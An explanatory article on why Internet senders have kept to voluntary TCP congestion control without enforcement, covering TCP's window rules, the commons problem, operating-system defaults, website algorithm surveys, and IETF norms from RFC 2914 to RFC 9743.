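# Why voluntary TCP congestion restraint persisted without enforcement

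## The puzzle of congestion restraint on the Internet

Congestion control keeps the computers that share the Internet from overloading it. It relies mostly on the machines at the network's edges, which send data more slowly when they detect signs of congestion. The great majority of senders have done this since the late 1980s, although almost nothing in the network forces them to, and a sender that didn't slow down could often take bandwidth from those that did. Network researchers have offered several explanations for why the convention lasted, not all of which are compatible.

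### How TCP slows down

The Internet carries data in packets, small blocks that travel separately from one router to the next. When packets reach a router faster than the outgoing link can carry them, the router holds the surplus in a queue. If the queue is full, the router discards new arrivals, which is called packet loss. The link that limits how fast data gets through is called the bottleneck. It usually carries many flows at once, where a flow is one stream of packets between two programs.

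The classic protocol for such a flow is TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, a set of rules that the two end machines follow. The receiver acknowledges the packets that reach it, and the sender resends any that are not acknowledged. The sender also limits how many packets it can have in transit at once, and this limit is called the congestion window. Each acknowledgement arrives one round trip after its packet is sent, so a window of 20 packets means a speed of about 20 packets per round trip. The rule for raising and lowering the window is called the congestion control algorithm.

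*TCP Congestion Control* (Allman, Paxson and Blanton, 2009) describes the standard algorithm. A sender starts a new connection without knowing the path's capacity, so it begins with a small window and adds one packet for every acknowledgement, which doubles the window each round trip. This phase is called slow start. When a packet loss indicates that the sender has exceeded the path's capacity, it halves the window (multiplicative decrease). It then adds about one packet per round trip until the next loss (additive increase). If acknowledgements stop and a timer runs out, the sender cuts the window to one packet and uses slow start to return to half its earlier size.

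Suppose a single flow on a path with room for 23 packets, counting those on the wire and those in the queue, and suppose that the sender repairs its losses without waiting for the timer. Starting from one packet, the window moves like this:

| Round trip | Window, in packets | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Slow start doubles the window |
| 6 | 32 | The queue overflows and the sender halves its window |
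| 7 to 14 | 16, 17, and so on to 23 | Additive increase |
| 15 | 24 | One packet too many: loss, and another halving |
| 16 to 27 | 12, 13, and so on to 23 | Additive increase |
| 28 | 24 | Loss, halving, and the cycle repeats |

From round trip 16 onward, the window swings between 12 and 24. It averages 18, and the flow loses one packet in every 234. If a second flow joins, losses come sooner and both senders settle at lower windows, though neither detects that the other exists.

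The two constants later used to judge good conduct, a half and one packet, began as sensible guesses in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988). Jacobson reasoned that a loss in a steady flow probably meant that one newcomer had arrived and taken half the bandwidth. He called this argument "handwaving" and thought the one-packet increase was "almost certainly too large".

In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. This was the first of a series of congestion collapses, in which a busy network delivers little useful data because it uses its capacity on packets that routers then drop or that senders have already sent. Jacobson and Mike Karels responded by putting seven new algorithms into the TCP code of Berkeley Unix, including slow start, a window that shrinks when packets are lost, and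 a better timer for deciding when to resend.

Jacobson tested the change by having four pairs of machines each send a megabyte across the same slow link. Under the old code, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions, one transfer ran at half a kilobyte per second, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. Under the new code, 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the four transfers together used the whole link, two running at 8 kilobytes per second and two at 4.5.

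### A rule that senders apply to themselves

All of this logic runs on the sender's machine. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* traces this to the Internet's original design goals. The Internet had to join many kinds of network and leave the management of resources distributed among them, so its designers could not count on every network to admit or refuse traffic in advance, and the job fell to the end systems. This made the fix of the late 1980s easy, because nothing inside the network had to change, but it also left every sender free to ignore it. An ordinary router forwards packets in the order they arrive and keeps no record of whether the sender halved its window after the last loss. Jacobson immediately recognized that endpoints can keep the total load within capacity, but only the routers, where flows meet, have enough information to divide that capacity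 fairly.

Allman and colleagues forbid a TCP sender to be more aggressive than the standard algorithms allow, and they add that the Internet relies "to a considerable degree" on the correct implementation of these algorithms. But the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open standards group that issues such rules, has no power to make anyone follow them. In its 2021 standard for congestion control in QUIC, a newer protocol that does much the same job as TCP, the IETF acknowledges that a sender "can unilaterally choose a different algorithm". The chosen algorithm must conform to IETF guidelines, but a router will still forward packets from a sender that ignores them.

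Deviation here means replacing the customary response with a more aggressive one to gain bandwidth. A sender can back off less after a loss, or grow its window faster between losses. Brown, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2020) observe in *On the Future of Congestion Control for the Public Internet* that researchers have long known that either change to the constants wins bandwidth. A sender can also start faster, although the accepted limit has risen over time. Allman and colleagues capped the opening window at between two and four packets, depending on packet size, whereas the IETF's QUIC standard recommends ten. Or a sender can open more connections, each with its own window, without any single connection breaking a rule. If ten users share a bottleneck and one of them opens four connections while the rest keep to one, that user holds four of thirteen roughly equal shares, about 31 per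 cent of the bandwidth instead of 10.

The most extreme case is a sender that ignores packet loss completely. Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated three TCP flows sharing a link with one flow that sent at a constant rate regardless of loss. The faster the constant-rate flow sent, the more the TCP flows backed off, until they got almost none of the link. Floyd and Fall concluded that users had "no concrete incentives" to practise congestion control, and that in some cases they benefited from not doing so.

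### The commons problem

Nagle described this structure before the collapse of 1986, in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (1985). A first-in, first-out queue gives the most service to whoever sends the most packets, so each host's best strategy is bad for the network as a whole. Nagle compared this to the prisoner's dilemma and, more closely, to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each gain by grazing one more animal together ruin the pasture. He thought that agreements to behave well suffice for small groups but tend to break down as numbers grow. In his view, the problem remained even though the players are computers running fixed programs, because someone may write a program to favour the machine it runs on. He expected commercial competition to produce transport software tuned this way, and believed he could already see signs of it in one workstation manufacturer's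 product.

The tragedy had still not happened eighteen years later, when Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, described the puzzle in *Congestion Control and the Tragedy of the Commons*, a post of 7 March 2003 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He compared the Internet to a highway, where extra cars increase the flow of traffic up to a point and then jam it. He wrote that everyone is better off if everyone backs off, but backing off is voluntary and each user has a selfish motive not to do it. By any rational analysis, he argued, the system should have ground to a halt, yet virtually everybody was complying.

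Felten considered three possible explanations. The first was that the average person does not know how to cheat, but someone who does could make and sell a product that cheats for them. The second was that Microsoft, which supplied most of the software on the Internet, was in effect choosing for most consumers and had its own interest in a network that worked. That also left unexplained why nobody else sold an add-on "booster". The third was that people are more public-spirited online than off, which he thought unlikely. He ended by asking his readers for help.

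The first two answers, ignorance and Microsoft's dominance, may well explain why ordinary users left their software alone. Felten objected that they do not explain why nobody sold faster software, since a seller needs only a few customers who care about speed. Nagle had predicted that such sellers would appear, and Felten wanted to know why they had not.

In 2001, the theoretical computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou asked which game has TCP congestion control as its Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Universal restraint is not an equilibrium in the game that Nagle and Felten describe, because any one sender gains by dropping it. If restraint is nonetheless stable, either the real payoffs differ from those in the commons story, or the senders are not the ones making the choice.

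### Two kinds of restraint

Congestion restraint can mean two things, and much of the disagreement depends on which one a writer means. The weaker kind is overload avoidance, which means slowing down enough to avoid persistent heavy loss. The stronger kind is TCP-friendliness, which Floyd and Fall define as sending no faster than a standard TCP connection would in the same circumstances.

The stronger kind has a formula behind it. If a standard flow's window swings between W/2 and W, it averages 3W/4, and each cycle lasts about W/2 round trips. A cycle therefore carries about 3W²/8 packets, of which the flow loses one. Writing p for the fraction of packets lost and solving for W gives

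average window ≈ 1.22 / √p

and dividing by the round-trip time gives the speed. For the flow in the table, with p at 1/234, the formula yields 18.7 packets against a true average of 18. Floyd and Fall proposed that routers use this relation as a test, treating any flow well above the line as unfriendly.

By the same arithmetic, a sender that cuts its window by an eighth after a loss instead of a half, and otherwise follows the standard, has an average window of about 2.74 / √p. It responds to congestion, halving its speed when the loss rate quadruples, just as a standard flow does. But it also runs at more than twice the speed of a standard flow facing the same losses, so it practises overload avoidance without being TCP-friendly. If every sender on the link copied it, the advantage would vanish and the loss rate would be about five times higher. For flows with an average window of 18 packets,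 it would be 2.3 per cent instead of 0.5, which is harmful but far from collapse.

A flow can also get this result without different constants. Floyd and Fall describe one that starts far too fast, reduces its rate when losses come, and still ends up with more than its competitors. BBR, a deployed algorithm from Google, mostly disregards loss and works from its own estimates of bandwidth and delay. Brown and colleagues cite tests in which one BBR flow held 35 to 40 per cent of a link against as many as 16 flows running CUBIC, the Linux default. An equal split among those 17 flows would have given it about 6 per cent. BBR's first version is an imperfect example, though, because it sometimes failed the weaker test too. Duke and Fairhurst report in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, the IETF's 2025 guidelines, that several such flows sharing a link with a small buffer caused sustained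 packet loss, a fault that later versions fixed.

Those guidelines treat the two kinds of restraint separately. Duke and Fairhurst want an algorithm facing extreme and persistent congestion either to stop sending or to slow to one packet per round trip and then leave ever longer gaps between packets. They count serious harm to standard flows against a proposal, but they do not require strict friendliness for approval. They cite HighSpeed TCP as a precedent, which the IETF published as an experimental specification even though it is not friendly to standard TCP in all environments.

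The rival explanations differ over who chose restraint and what they stood to lose by abandoning it. A handful of operating-system vendors may have decided for everyone by shipping restraint as the default. The engineers who wrote that software may have held one another to the norms of the IETF, which Floyd (2000) helped put in writing in *Congestion Control Principles*. Some of Felten's readers replied that an aggressive sender harms its own connection. The gain from cheating may also have been too small to bother with, a possibility that Akella and colleagues examined in a model they named the TCP Game. Would-be cheats may have feared retaliation from other senders, or controls imposed by network operators. An explanation can account for one kind of restraint but not the other. Damage to its own connection might well deter a sender from flooding a link, but not from quietly taking a double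 share.

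## Operating-system defaults chosen by a few vendors

Congestion control code usually sits in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and almost everyone leaves the algorithm at its default. Linux (which includes Android), Windows and Apple's systems run most of the world's phones, PCs and servers. If defaults determine how most machines handle congestion, then a small number of engineers chose restraint for billions of them.

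Vendors' control of defaults would explain much of why restraint persisted. Nagle expected agreements to behave well to fail as the number of hosts grew, but the number of people who decide what code ships stayed small, and that may be the number that matters. This explanation also doesn't require users to be public-spirited. If someone would happily take a neighbour's bandwidth, their machine still backs off because its operating system does so by default.

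### How the defaults changed

Most systems of the 1990s ran Reno or its successor, NewReno. Reno takes its name from a 1990 release of Berkeley Unix, and NewReno recovers better when several packets are lost at once. Both use the standard rule of halving the sending window after a loss and growing it by one packet per round trip. Vendors began to replace them in 2004.

| System | New default | When |
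|---|---|---|
| Linux | BIC | 2004, kernel 2.6.8 |
| Linux | CUBIC | November 2006, kernel 2.6.19 |
| Windows Server | Compound TCP | 2008, Windows Server 2008 |
| Apple OS X | CUBIC | October 2014, version 10.10 |
| Windows | CUBIC | October 2017, Windows 10 version 1709 |

The old rule was very slow on fast, long-distance paths. A Reno flow that loses a packet at a window of 10,000 drops to 5,000 and needs 5,000 round trips to climb back, which takes more than eight minutes if each round trip lasts a tenth of a second. CUBIC drops only to 7,000, and its growth depends on the time since the loss, not on the number of round trips:

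window = 0.4 (t − K)³ + W

Here W is the window at the last loss, t is the time since then in seconds, and K is the time the curve takes to return to W, just under 20 seconds in this example. The window grows quickly at first, levels off near W, and speeds up again if no loss occurs there. BIC, an earlier answer to the same problem, could take too much bandwidth from standard flows on slower or shorter paths, and CUBIC's designers set out to correct that.

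Linux shipped CUBIC as its default more than eleven years before the IETF first described the algorithm, in an informational document of February 2018. The standards-track version, *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks* (Xu, Ha and colleagues, August 2023), cited more than a decade of deployment as evidence that the algorithm was safe. It also amended Allman and colleagues' 2009 rules to allow what the IETF calls CUBIC's "occasionally more aggressive sending behavior". Strictly speaking, Linux machines had been out of line with the standard for years. Microsoft also shipped its algorithm, Compound TCP, before taking it to the IETF, where it reached only a draft that later lapsed. Compound TCP speeds up while delays are low and falls back towards Reno when a queue builds.

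The standards body followed the vendors, as the defaults explanation would predict. The vendors also made the standard response to congestion more aggressive, but only moderately, and none shipped a default that ignored congestion.

### Congestion control as an institution

Avramopoulos (2018), in *On incremental deployability*, describes TCP congestion control as an institution in the economist Douglass North's sense, a constraint that people devise to shape their dealings with one another. Typical users lack the skill to change the code that imposes this constraint, but operating-system makers such as Microsoft and Apple could change it easily, as could content providers such as Google, which run their own servers. Avramopoulos infers that the code survives because these firms choose to keep it, and that their choice reflects their incentives. He likens this to the way communities manage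 a common resource. He also notes that network operators never deployed the router mechanisms that Floyd and Fall, among others, proposed against aggressive senders.

Linux alone replaced its default congestion-control algorithm twice in under three years, so Avramopoulos's statement that the lines of code "remain intact" is not quite accurate. Senders kept slowing down in response to congestion, but the amount by which they slowed changed. His account also has to explain why vendors, rather than users, hold back. He argues that each firm does so because it expects the others to retaliate.

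Some kernel developers have held back out of concern for the network. In *Increase tcp initial window* (2013), a mailing-list thread for the open-source system NetBSD, developers discussed whether administrators should be able to set the size of the initial window. One participant argued against letting end users' administrators adjust it over a wide range, warning of a tragedy of the commons and possibly congestion collapse. Another cited white papers, including Google's, in favour of a larger window. NetBSD has few users, but the first participant was plainly thinking about other people's traffic. *Should BBR be the default TCP Congestion Control Protocol?* (2025) applies a similar standard to Linux, listing fairness to other flows, along with throughput and latency, among the things any default must deliver.

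### Why a large vendor gains little

Self-interest may point the same way. Suppose that N flows share a bottleneck and that one vendor's software controls a fraction s of them. Suppose also that throughput is proportional to aggressiveness, so that a flow k times as aggressive as its neighbours gets k times as much. While every sender uses the same algorithm, each flow gets 1/N of the capacity. If the vendor then makes its flows k times as aggressive, each of them counts as k ordinary flows, and the total rises from N to N(sk + 1 − s). Each of the vendor's flows now gets k/[N(sk + 1 − s)] of the capacity. Dividing by the old share of 1/N gives the gain:

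gain = k / (sk + 1 − s)

The table shows what happens when the vendor doubles its aggressiveness (k = 2). The values in the last column follow from the square-root relation between window and loss if round-trip times stay the same.

| Vendor's share of flows (s) | Throughput of its flows | Throughput of other flows | Loss rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | × 1.05 | × 0.53 | × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | × 1.33 | × 0.67 | × 2.3 |
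| 0.1 | × 1.82 | × 0.91 | × 1.2 |
| 0.01 | × 1.98 | × 0.99 | × 1.02 |

If a vendor with nine-tenths of all flows made its TCP more aggressive, it would mostly take bandwidth from its own customers. They would get 5 per cent more speed and more than three times the packet loss. However aggressive the vendor became, it could multiply their speed by at most 1/s, where s is its share of flows, which is a gain of 11 per cent. A vendor with one flow in a hundred would almost double its customers' speed, and other users would barely notice. This supports Felten's suggestion about Microsoft, since a near-monopolist has little to gain by cheating.

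The proportionality assumption is reasonable for some kinds of deviation, such as opening several standard connections at once, and *TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) uses it for that case. Each user's share is proportional to their number of connections if round-trip times are equal, as in the earlier example of four connections out of thirteen. The assumption fits BBR less well, because a BBR flow's share of a link depends little on how many CUBIC flows compete with it.

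A bigger difficulty is that s depends on who controls the sending machines. Congestion control runs on those machines, and most traffic consists of downloads. Two of Felten's readers, Carl Witty and Karl-Friedrich Lenz, made this point in Princeton CITP's *Reader Replies on Congestion and the Commons*, arguing that big servers were the most likely to cheat. Microsoft's share of desktop computers in 2003 is therefore a poor guide to who controlled the flows coming down to those desktops. That share mattered more for uploads. In a home where every computer runs Windows, s on the outgoing link is 1 and the gain is zero.

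The formula can explain restraint by a near-monopolist, but a market split among three or four vendors still has a commons problem. If two vendors each control half the flows, the first to double its aggressiveness raises its throughput by a third, and the second then has the same reason to follow. Once both have done so, neither is any faster and the loss rate has quadrupled. With so few vendors, though, it may be easier to reach an understanding.

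### What happened when people could bypass the default

If restraint persisted only because people could not change the defaults or did not know how, it should have weakened wherever changing them became easy. Several developments since the late 1990s test this.

Felten had asked why nobody sold a "booster". Three of his readers pointed out that "Internet accelerator" programs did exist, though not from mainstream vendors, and Wim Lewis suggested that they worked by opening several connections at once. A downloader has few other options, because software on the receiving machine can request a file in pieces but can't replace the server's congestion control algorithm. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2005 that more and more users were adopting such tools, such as FlashGet. In the simplest version of their model, where extra connections carry no penalty, each user always gains by opening another,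 so the only equilibrium is for everyone to open the maximum number. Peer-to-peer programs did something similar. A contributor to *Are we doing sliding window in the Internet?*, a 2007 thread on a mailing list for network researchers, complained that programs with many simultaneous sessions override the rough fairness of cooperative congestion control. Neither source gives a number of users, but both describe the practice as common, so the market Felten thought was missing did partly exist. Its products opened more standard connections but didn't change how each one responded to congestion.

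Web browsers spread the same technique much further. The 1999 HTTP standard set a limit of two connections per browser to any one server, but around 2008 the leading browsers moved to six. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, used Chrome to visit 17 video, audio and calling services, and saw a maximum of between three and six connections open at once. Browsers opened more connections partly to gain bandwidth and partly because an older web connection could handle only one request at a time. By changing this default, a few vendors weakened restraint and made their users' downloads compete more aggressively, without the users asking for it. Defaults therefore explain why billions of machines behave alike, but they do not by themselves explain why the common behaviour is considerate.

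Linux has let server administrators replace the default algorithm with a single command since 2005, and Mishra and colleagues count twelve options in a recent kernel. One of them, Scalable TCP, cuts its window by only an eighth after a loss, like the sender in the earlier example that ran at more than twice the standard speed. When Mishra and colleagues surveyed 20,000 popular websites in 2023, they found Scalable TCP on 18 of them when measuring from Ohio, on six from Singapore, and on none from Paris, Mumbai or São Paulo. They did not find HighSpeed TCP, another aggressive option, on any site. Ignorance can hardly be the whole reason these algorithms are so rare, because the people who run popular websites know how to change the default.

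Inertia is harder to rule out. Of the sites that ran BBR's first version in 2019 and were measured again in 2023, 86 per cent still ran it, although Google had released a second version in 2019 that was gentler on other traffic. Linux comes with the first version, so even administrators who had rejected the default algorithm mostly stayed with what the kernel supplied.

TCP Brutal goes much further than any of these. This Linux kernel module sends at whatever rate the user sets and does not slow down when packets are lost. A one-line script installs it, according to the project's own page, Hysteria's *TCP Brutal*. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Is Custom Congestion Control a Bad Idea for Circumvention Tools?*, tested it on a link of 100 megabits per second with 5 per cent random loss. Brutal kept using the available bandwidth, while CUBIC's rate fell to a tiny fraction of that. When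 the researchers halved a link's capacity mid-transfer, BBR settled at the new rate, but Brutal treated the shortage as loss and sent even faster. Brutal therefore fails the weaker test of overload avoidance as well as that of TCP-friendliness.

Brutal has nevertheless remained a specialist tool. Its developers promote it for proxies that carry traffic across congested national borders, often to get round censorship. Wang and colleagues cite loss rates of 10 to 50 per cent on such routes. They found that BBR performs nearly as well as Brutal until losses reach about 20 per cent, so most users have little reason to want anything more aggressive. No survey of websites has looked for Brutal by name, and some of the servers that researchers fail to classify could be running it. But anyone with a Linux server has been able to get for free what Felten imagined someone selling, and few seem to have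 done so.

### Programs that bring their own algorithm

Application developers can also bypass the kernel's algorithm, as the file-sharing program BitTorrent did with its own protocol, µTP. CurveCP's *Usable security for the Internet* explains that µTP slows down when delays rise as well as when packets are lost. This makes it gentler than the kernel's default, though BitTorrent's developers were free to make it more aggressive.

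QUIC code usually runs as part of an ordinary program, so a company can change its congestion control algorithm without waiting for a new kernel. Weyulu (2025), in *Towards a Robust and Reproducible Evaluation Framework for Congestion Control Algorithms*, expects the variety of algorithms to grow as content providers design their own or adapt existing ones. So far the published code has stayed close to what the kernels offer. Mishra and colleagues tested the versions of the three familiar algorithms in 11 QUIC implementations, from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and others. All 11 included CUBIC, seven Reno and four BBR.

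Some of the copies do not closely match the Linux original. On a scale where 1 means identical behavior, the CUBIC versions ranged from 0 for Mozilla's to 0.95 for that of LiteSpeed, a maker of web server software. A low score can mean that a version is either more or less aggressive than the original, so these scores do not show widespread cheating.

Of the 20,000 sites in the 2023 survey, 8.9 per cent answered QUIC requests. Most of those belonged to Facebook or used the hosting company Cloudflare, and all of them ran the same algorithm over QUIC as over TCP. Site counts understate QUIC's importance, because Meta already used it for 75 per cent of its traffic.

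The kernel's default algorithm still influences programmers who are free to choose another. When the developers of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, added CUBIC to Java's core libraries, their entry for the change quoted the IETF's statement that Linux, Windows and Apple systems all use CUBIC by default. Copying the usual choice saves work and is easy to defend, so the default can persist as a convention even where the kernel no longer imposes it.

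### Which algorithms servers run now

The two broadest recent surveys both measured the 20,000 most popular websites on a list kept by Alexa, a web-traffic company, from Ohio, Paris, Mumbai, Singapore and São Paulo. For *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census*, Mishra, Sun and colleagues (2019) used a tool that opened hundreds of connections to each site, dropped packets on purpose and recorded how the server's window responded. By 2023 most sites were blocking such probes as hostile, so for the second survey Mishra and colleagues built Nebby, which delays packets near the receiver, estimates how much data the server has in transit, and matches changes in that amount against known algorithms. Nebby was 96.7 per cent accurate on servers that the researchers had set up themselves.

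| | July to October 2019 | June to October 2023, range across locations |
|---|---|---|
| CUBIC | 36% | 35–44% |
| BBR, all versions | 22% | 6–16% |
| Reno or NewReno | about 1% | 8–15% |
| Not identified | 32% | 18–38% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the tools differ and just over half of the sites appear in both lists. Much of Reno's apparent rise comes from sites that the first survey could not classify or did not include. The 2019 census predicted that some form of BBR would overtake CUBIC, but four years later CUBIC still ran on more sites. Among sites in both surveys, 12 per cent had switched from BBR back to CUBIC. Cloudflare hosted most of these, so its decision probably accounts for several hundred of the switches. A small number of organisations still chose the algorithm for most sites, but hosting companies now made some of the choices that kernel maintainers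 had made before.

BBR's share is larger when measured by traffic instead of by number of sites. In 2019 it already carried more than 40 per cent of downstream traffic and was ahead of CUBIC among the 250 most popular sites, according to Mishra's slides for a 2020 IETF meeting. The 2023 survey lists nine large services that together accounted for 56 per cent of Internet traffic. Facebook and Disney+, the two that ran CUBIC, carried 11 of those 56 percentage points. Google, Amazon and Prime Video, all on versions of BBR, carried 21. Apple, TikTok and Hulu carried another 11 with an undocumented algorithm that the researchers associate with Akamai, a company that delivers content for other firms. Netflix carried the remaining 14 with Reno, then still the default in FreeBSD, which its servers use.

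The newest census covers video, which makes up most Internet traffic. Earlier tools classified video poorly because players download it in bursts. In *VCCAnalyzer*, Kaneria, Ware and Seshan (2025) played videos through a link slowed to between 1 and 5 megabits per second. They recorded how the queue at that link filled and drained, smoothed over the pauses between bursts, and compared the result with recordings of known algorithms. On their own test servers, the method made no errors, while Nebby was 60 per cent accurate.

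Eight of the ten services they measured used BBR. YouTube, TikTok, Twitch and HBO Max used its third version, and Hulu, CNN, Dailymotion and Disney+ used an earlier one. The *New York Times* used CUBIC, and Vimeo's algorithm matched none in the collection. The results for Disney+, Hulu and TikTok had been different in 2023, which may reflect either a real change or Nebby's trouble with video. Ware, Philip and colleagues (2024) found in *CCAnalyzer* that Akamai had largely replaced its own algorithm with BBR, which gives some support for a real change at Hulu and TikTok. Ten services are a small sample, though they include some of the largest senders.

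No census of similar breadth has appeared in 2026. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) still describes CUBIC as dominant, based on earlier measurements, and reports that BBR's third version serves google.com and YouTube. Google was running that version by June 2023, but its specification, by Cardwell and colleagues, was still an IETF draft in March 2026. CUBIC was also deployed before it was documented.

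The operating-system default remains a good guide to which congestion control most websites use, but a poor guide for the heaviest senders. Those senders also have little reason for restraint under the vendor-share argument. Google's sites carried about 14 per cent of traffic in 2023. If that were also Google's share of the flows at a typical bottleneck, making those flows twice as aggressive would make each one about 1.76 times as fast.

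Engineers disagree about whether such changes amount to deviation. In *TCP "experiments"*, a 2013 thread on a research mailing list, one contributor complained that a sender with an opening window of ten packets harms a neighbour who starts with two, and described the Internet as "a perfect anarchy". Crowcroft (2013), a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that many of the changes made by Google and others benefit everybody, for instance by reducing the number of packets needed to open a connection. A single default may matter even less in future if content providers tune congestion control separately for each service and each part of the network, as *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (2025) proposes.

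## IETF norms and reputation among engineers

Relatively few engineers decide how operating systems and large websites respond to congestion. Many of them read the same mailing lists, review one another's papers and attend IETF meetings, held three times a year. They may have shown restraint because this community had agreed on how a sender should behave and would notice if someone did otherwise. That would explain why the people who set the defaults chose considerate ones.

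A norm is a shared view of what is acceptable, and it can guide an engineer even when nobody is watching. Concern for reputation is a separate motive. It deters a firm or an engineer from breaking the norm only if somebody can detect the breach and the people who hear about it would think less of whoever was responsible.

### What the IETF asked for in 2000

The IETF publishes its decisions in numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments). The main statement of the norm is RFC 2914, *Congestion Control Principles*, which Floyd edited. In the April 2000 draft, Floyd described it as a future "Informational" document, a label that carries no recommendation. By September the IETF had promoted it to a "Best Current Practice", which is a formal recommendation.

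Floyd gave two main reasons for congestion control, preventing congestion collapse and ensuring fairness. Jacobson's changes had largely fixed the kind of collapse seen in 1986, when senders kept resending packets unnecessarily. Floyd was more worried about packets that use capacity on one link before a router drops them at the next. In a simulation, three TCP flows shared a link of 1.5 megabits per second with one flow that had no congestion control. That flow then crossed a second link with 9 per cent of the first link's capacity. All figures below are percentages of the shared link's capacity.

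| Sending rate of the uncontrolled flow | Delivered for that flow | Delivered for the three TCP flows | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 26.3 | 8.4 | 64.5 | 72.8 |
| 65.7 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| 105.2 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 11.8 |

The uncontrolled flow gained nothing by sending faster than its second link could carry, but the excess packets displaced most of the useful traffic on the first link.

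TCP flows share a link reasonably evenly only if they run compatible algorithms. Floyd feared that a vendor would make its TCP more aggressive to advertise a "faster TCP", that competitors would follow, and that this escalation would leave the Internet chronically congested. Browsers could start a similar escalation by opening more connections.

Avoiding overload and sharing bandwidth fairly require different kinds of restraint. Floyd wrote that any algorithm that avoids a high sending rate when losses are high should be enough to prevent collapse from undelivered packets. Fairness requires TCP-friendliness, which she called TCP-compatibility and described as "a significant though not crippling constraint". A sender could, for example, calculate a steady rate from the long-term loss rate instead of halving its window after every loss, provided that it used no more bandwidth than a standard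 TCP flow would.

Floyd mainly addressed the people who design protocols and ship software. She thought a few users subverting congestion control posed little risk to the whole network, but widespread deployment of software that did so would be dangerous. She expected designers to bring any change that might affect global congestion, such as a larger initial window, to the IETF, and left them free to make harmless changes on their own. She also quoted an earlier IETF document, according to which designs more aggressive than TCP would face "a great burden of proof".

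### TCP-friendliness and the rules that followed

Jamshid Mahdavi and Floyd were already using the term "TCP-friendly" in a note to a research mailing list in January 1997. Two years later, Floyd and Fall based their definition on a flow's long-term rate, so the flow need not react to each loss as TCP would. They compared that rate with the rate of the most aggressive TCP that conforms to the standard.

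TCP-friendliness therefore compares a flow with existing practice rather than applying an independent theory of fair shares. Floyd and Fall acknowledged that the IETF might one day permit a more aggressive TCP, which would raise the limit for everyone else. The test also applies to one connection at a time, so four connections opened by one user can each pass. Floyd's principles left open whether a "flow" should mean a connection, a pair of machines or a single machine, and described this as partly a policy question for the IETF.

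The IETF extended the norm to programs that use UDP, a minimal protocol with no congestion control. *Unicast UDP Usage Guidelines* (Eggert and Fairhurst, 2008) pointed out that even a modest program can cause trouble, because five 1,500-byte packets in one second are too much for a path of 56 kilobits per second. The current version, *UDP Usage Guidelines* (RFC 8085; Eggert et al., 2017), requires programs using UDP to prevent congestion collapse and establish "some degree of fairness" with other traffic. It recommends that a program sending only a little data average no more than one packet per round trip, or one every three seconds if it cannot measure the round trip.

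The IETF adopted RFC 5033 (Floyd and Allman, 2007) for new congestion control algorithms and replaced it with RFC 9743 (Duke and Fairhurst) in March 2025.

| | RFC 2914 (2000) | RFC 5033 (2007) | RFC 9743 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent heavy loss | Avoid a high sending rate | Stop, or back off in stages to very low rates | The same |
| Effect on standard flows | Use no more bandwidth than standard TCP | Significant harm is "suspect", but strict friendliness is not required | The same, with added delay and loss also counting as harm |
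| Status of a new algorithm | Aggressive designs carry the burden of proof | Experimental at first | Standards track at once, if evidence from wide deployment shows it is safe |

The requirement to avoid overload survived all three documents almost unchanged, while the demand for friendliness became a matter of degree.

RFC 9743 requires specific evaluations of a proposed congestion control algorithm but sets almost no thresholds for the results. Authors must test a proposal against the IETF's standard algorithms, check whether it can starve other flows, examine how it affects short transfers, and explain any departure from Floyd's principles. An algorithm for general use needs IETF consensus, and the abstract of its specification must state whether the community considers it safe. However, the RFC does not specify how much bandwidth a new algorithm may take from an old one, and if a proposal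 misses one of the criteria it "should" meet, the community decides whether that is acceptable and records the decision. A contributor to *Are we doing sliding window in the Internet?* had defended this approach in 2007, arguing that different proposals need different kinds of evidence, so nobody could define in advance what would be sufficient.

The rules also govern only what the IETF publishes, and publication does not control deployment. Duke and Fairhurst concede that CUBIC and BBR were both widely deployed before IETF publication. Their rules may favour a firm that deploys early. An algorithm without evidence from Internet-scale use must start as Experimental, and experimental algorithms should not be defaults. One that has already run at that scale can apply directly for the standards track.

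### Compound TCP and the IETF

Microsoft tested the norm when it developed Compound TCP. Before Windows Vista was released, a contributor to the end-to-end research mailing list thread *TCP and Implementation Related Questions* could find no IETF draft describing the algorithm and concluded that Microsoft had "not bothered with the IETF". The contributor doubted that this endangered the network and called the importance of TCP-friendliness an illusion. In January 2007, Lloyd Wood brought up Microsoft's changes again in *Are we doing sliding window in the Internet?* and remarked that "Standards bodies don't ship code." Anil Agarwal, an engineer at the satellite company ViaSat, replied "Yikes !!" and asked what had become of joint trials by vendors and the IETF before wide deployment.

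The alarm was partly premature. Vista included Compound TCP but left it off by default. Windows Server 2008, which turned it on, was still a year from release.

A month after that exchange, Microsoft invited its likely critics to a two-day workshop. Microsoft Research's *High-Speed TCP Workshop 2007* (2016) lists Floyd, Fall, Lars Eggert of the IETF, and Injong Rhee, co-designer of BIC and CUBIC, among the guests. The organisers wanted feedback on Compound TCP and common guidelines for testing such algorithms before deployment. Floyd's slides for the workshop, *Standardizing New Congestion Control Algorithms* (2007), listed Linux and BIC as an example of a system that had bypassed the IETF, and added Windows Server and Compound TCP with a question mark.

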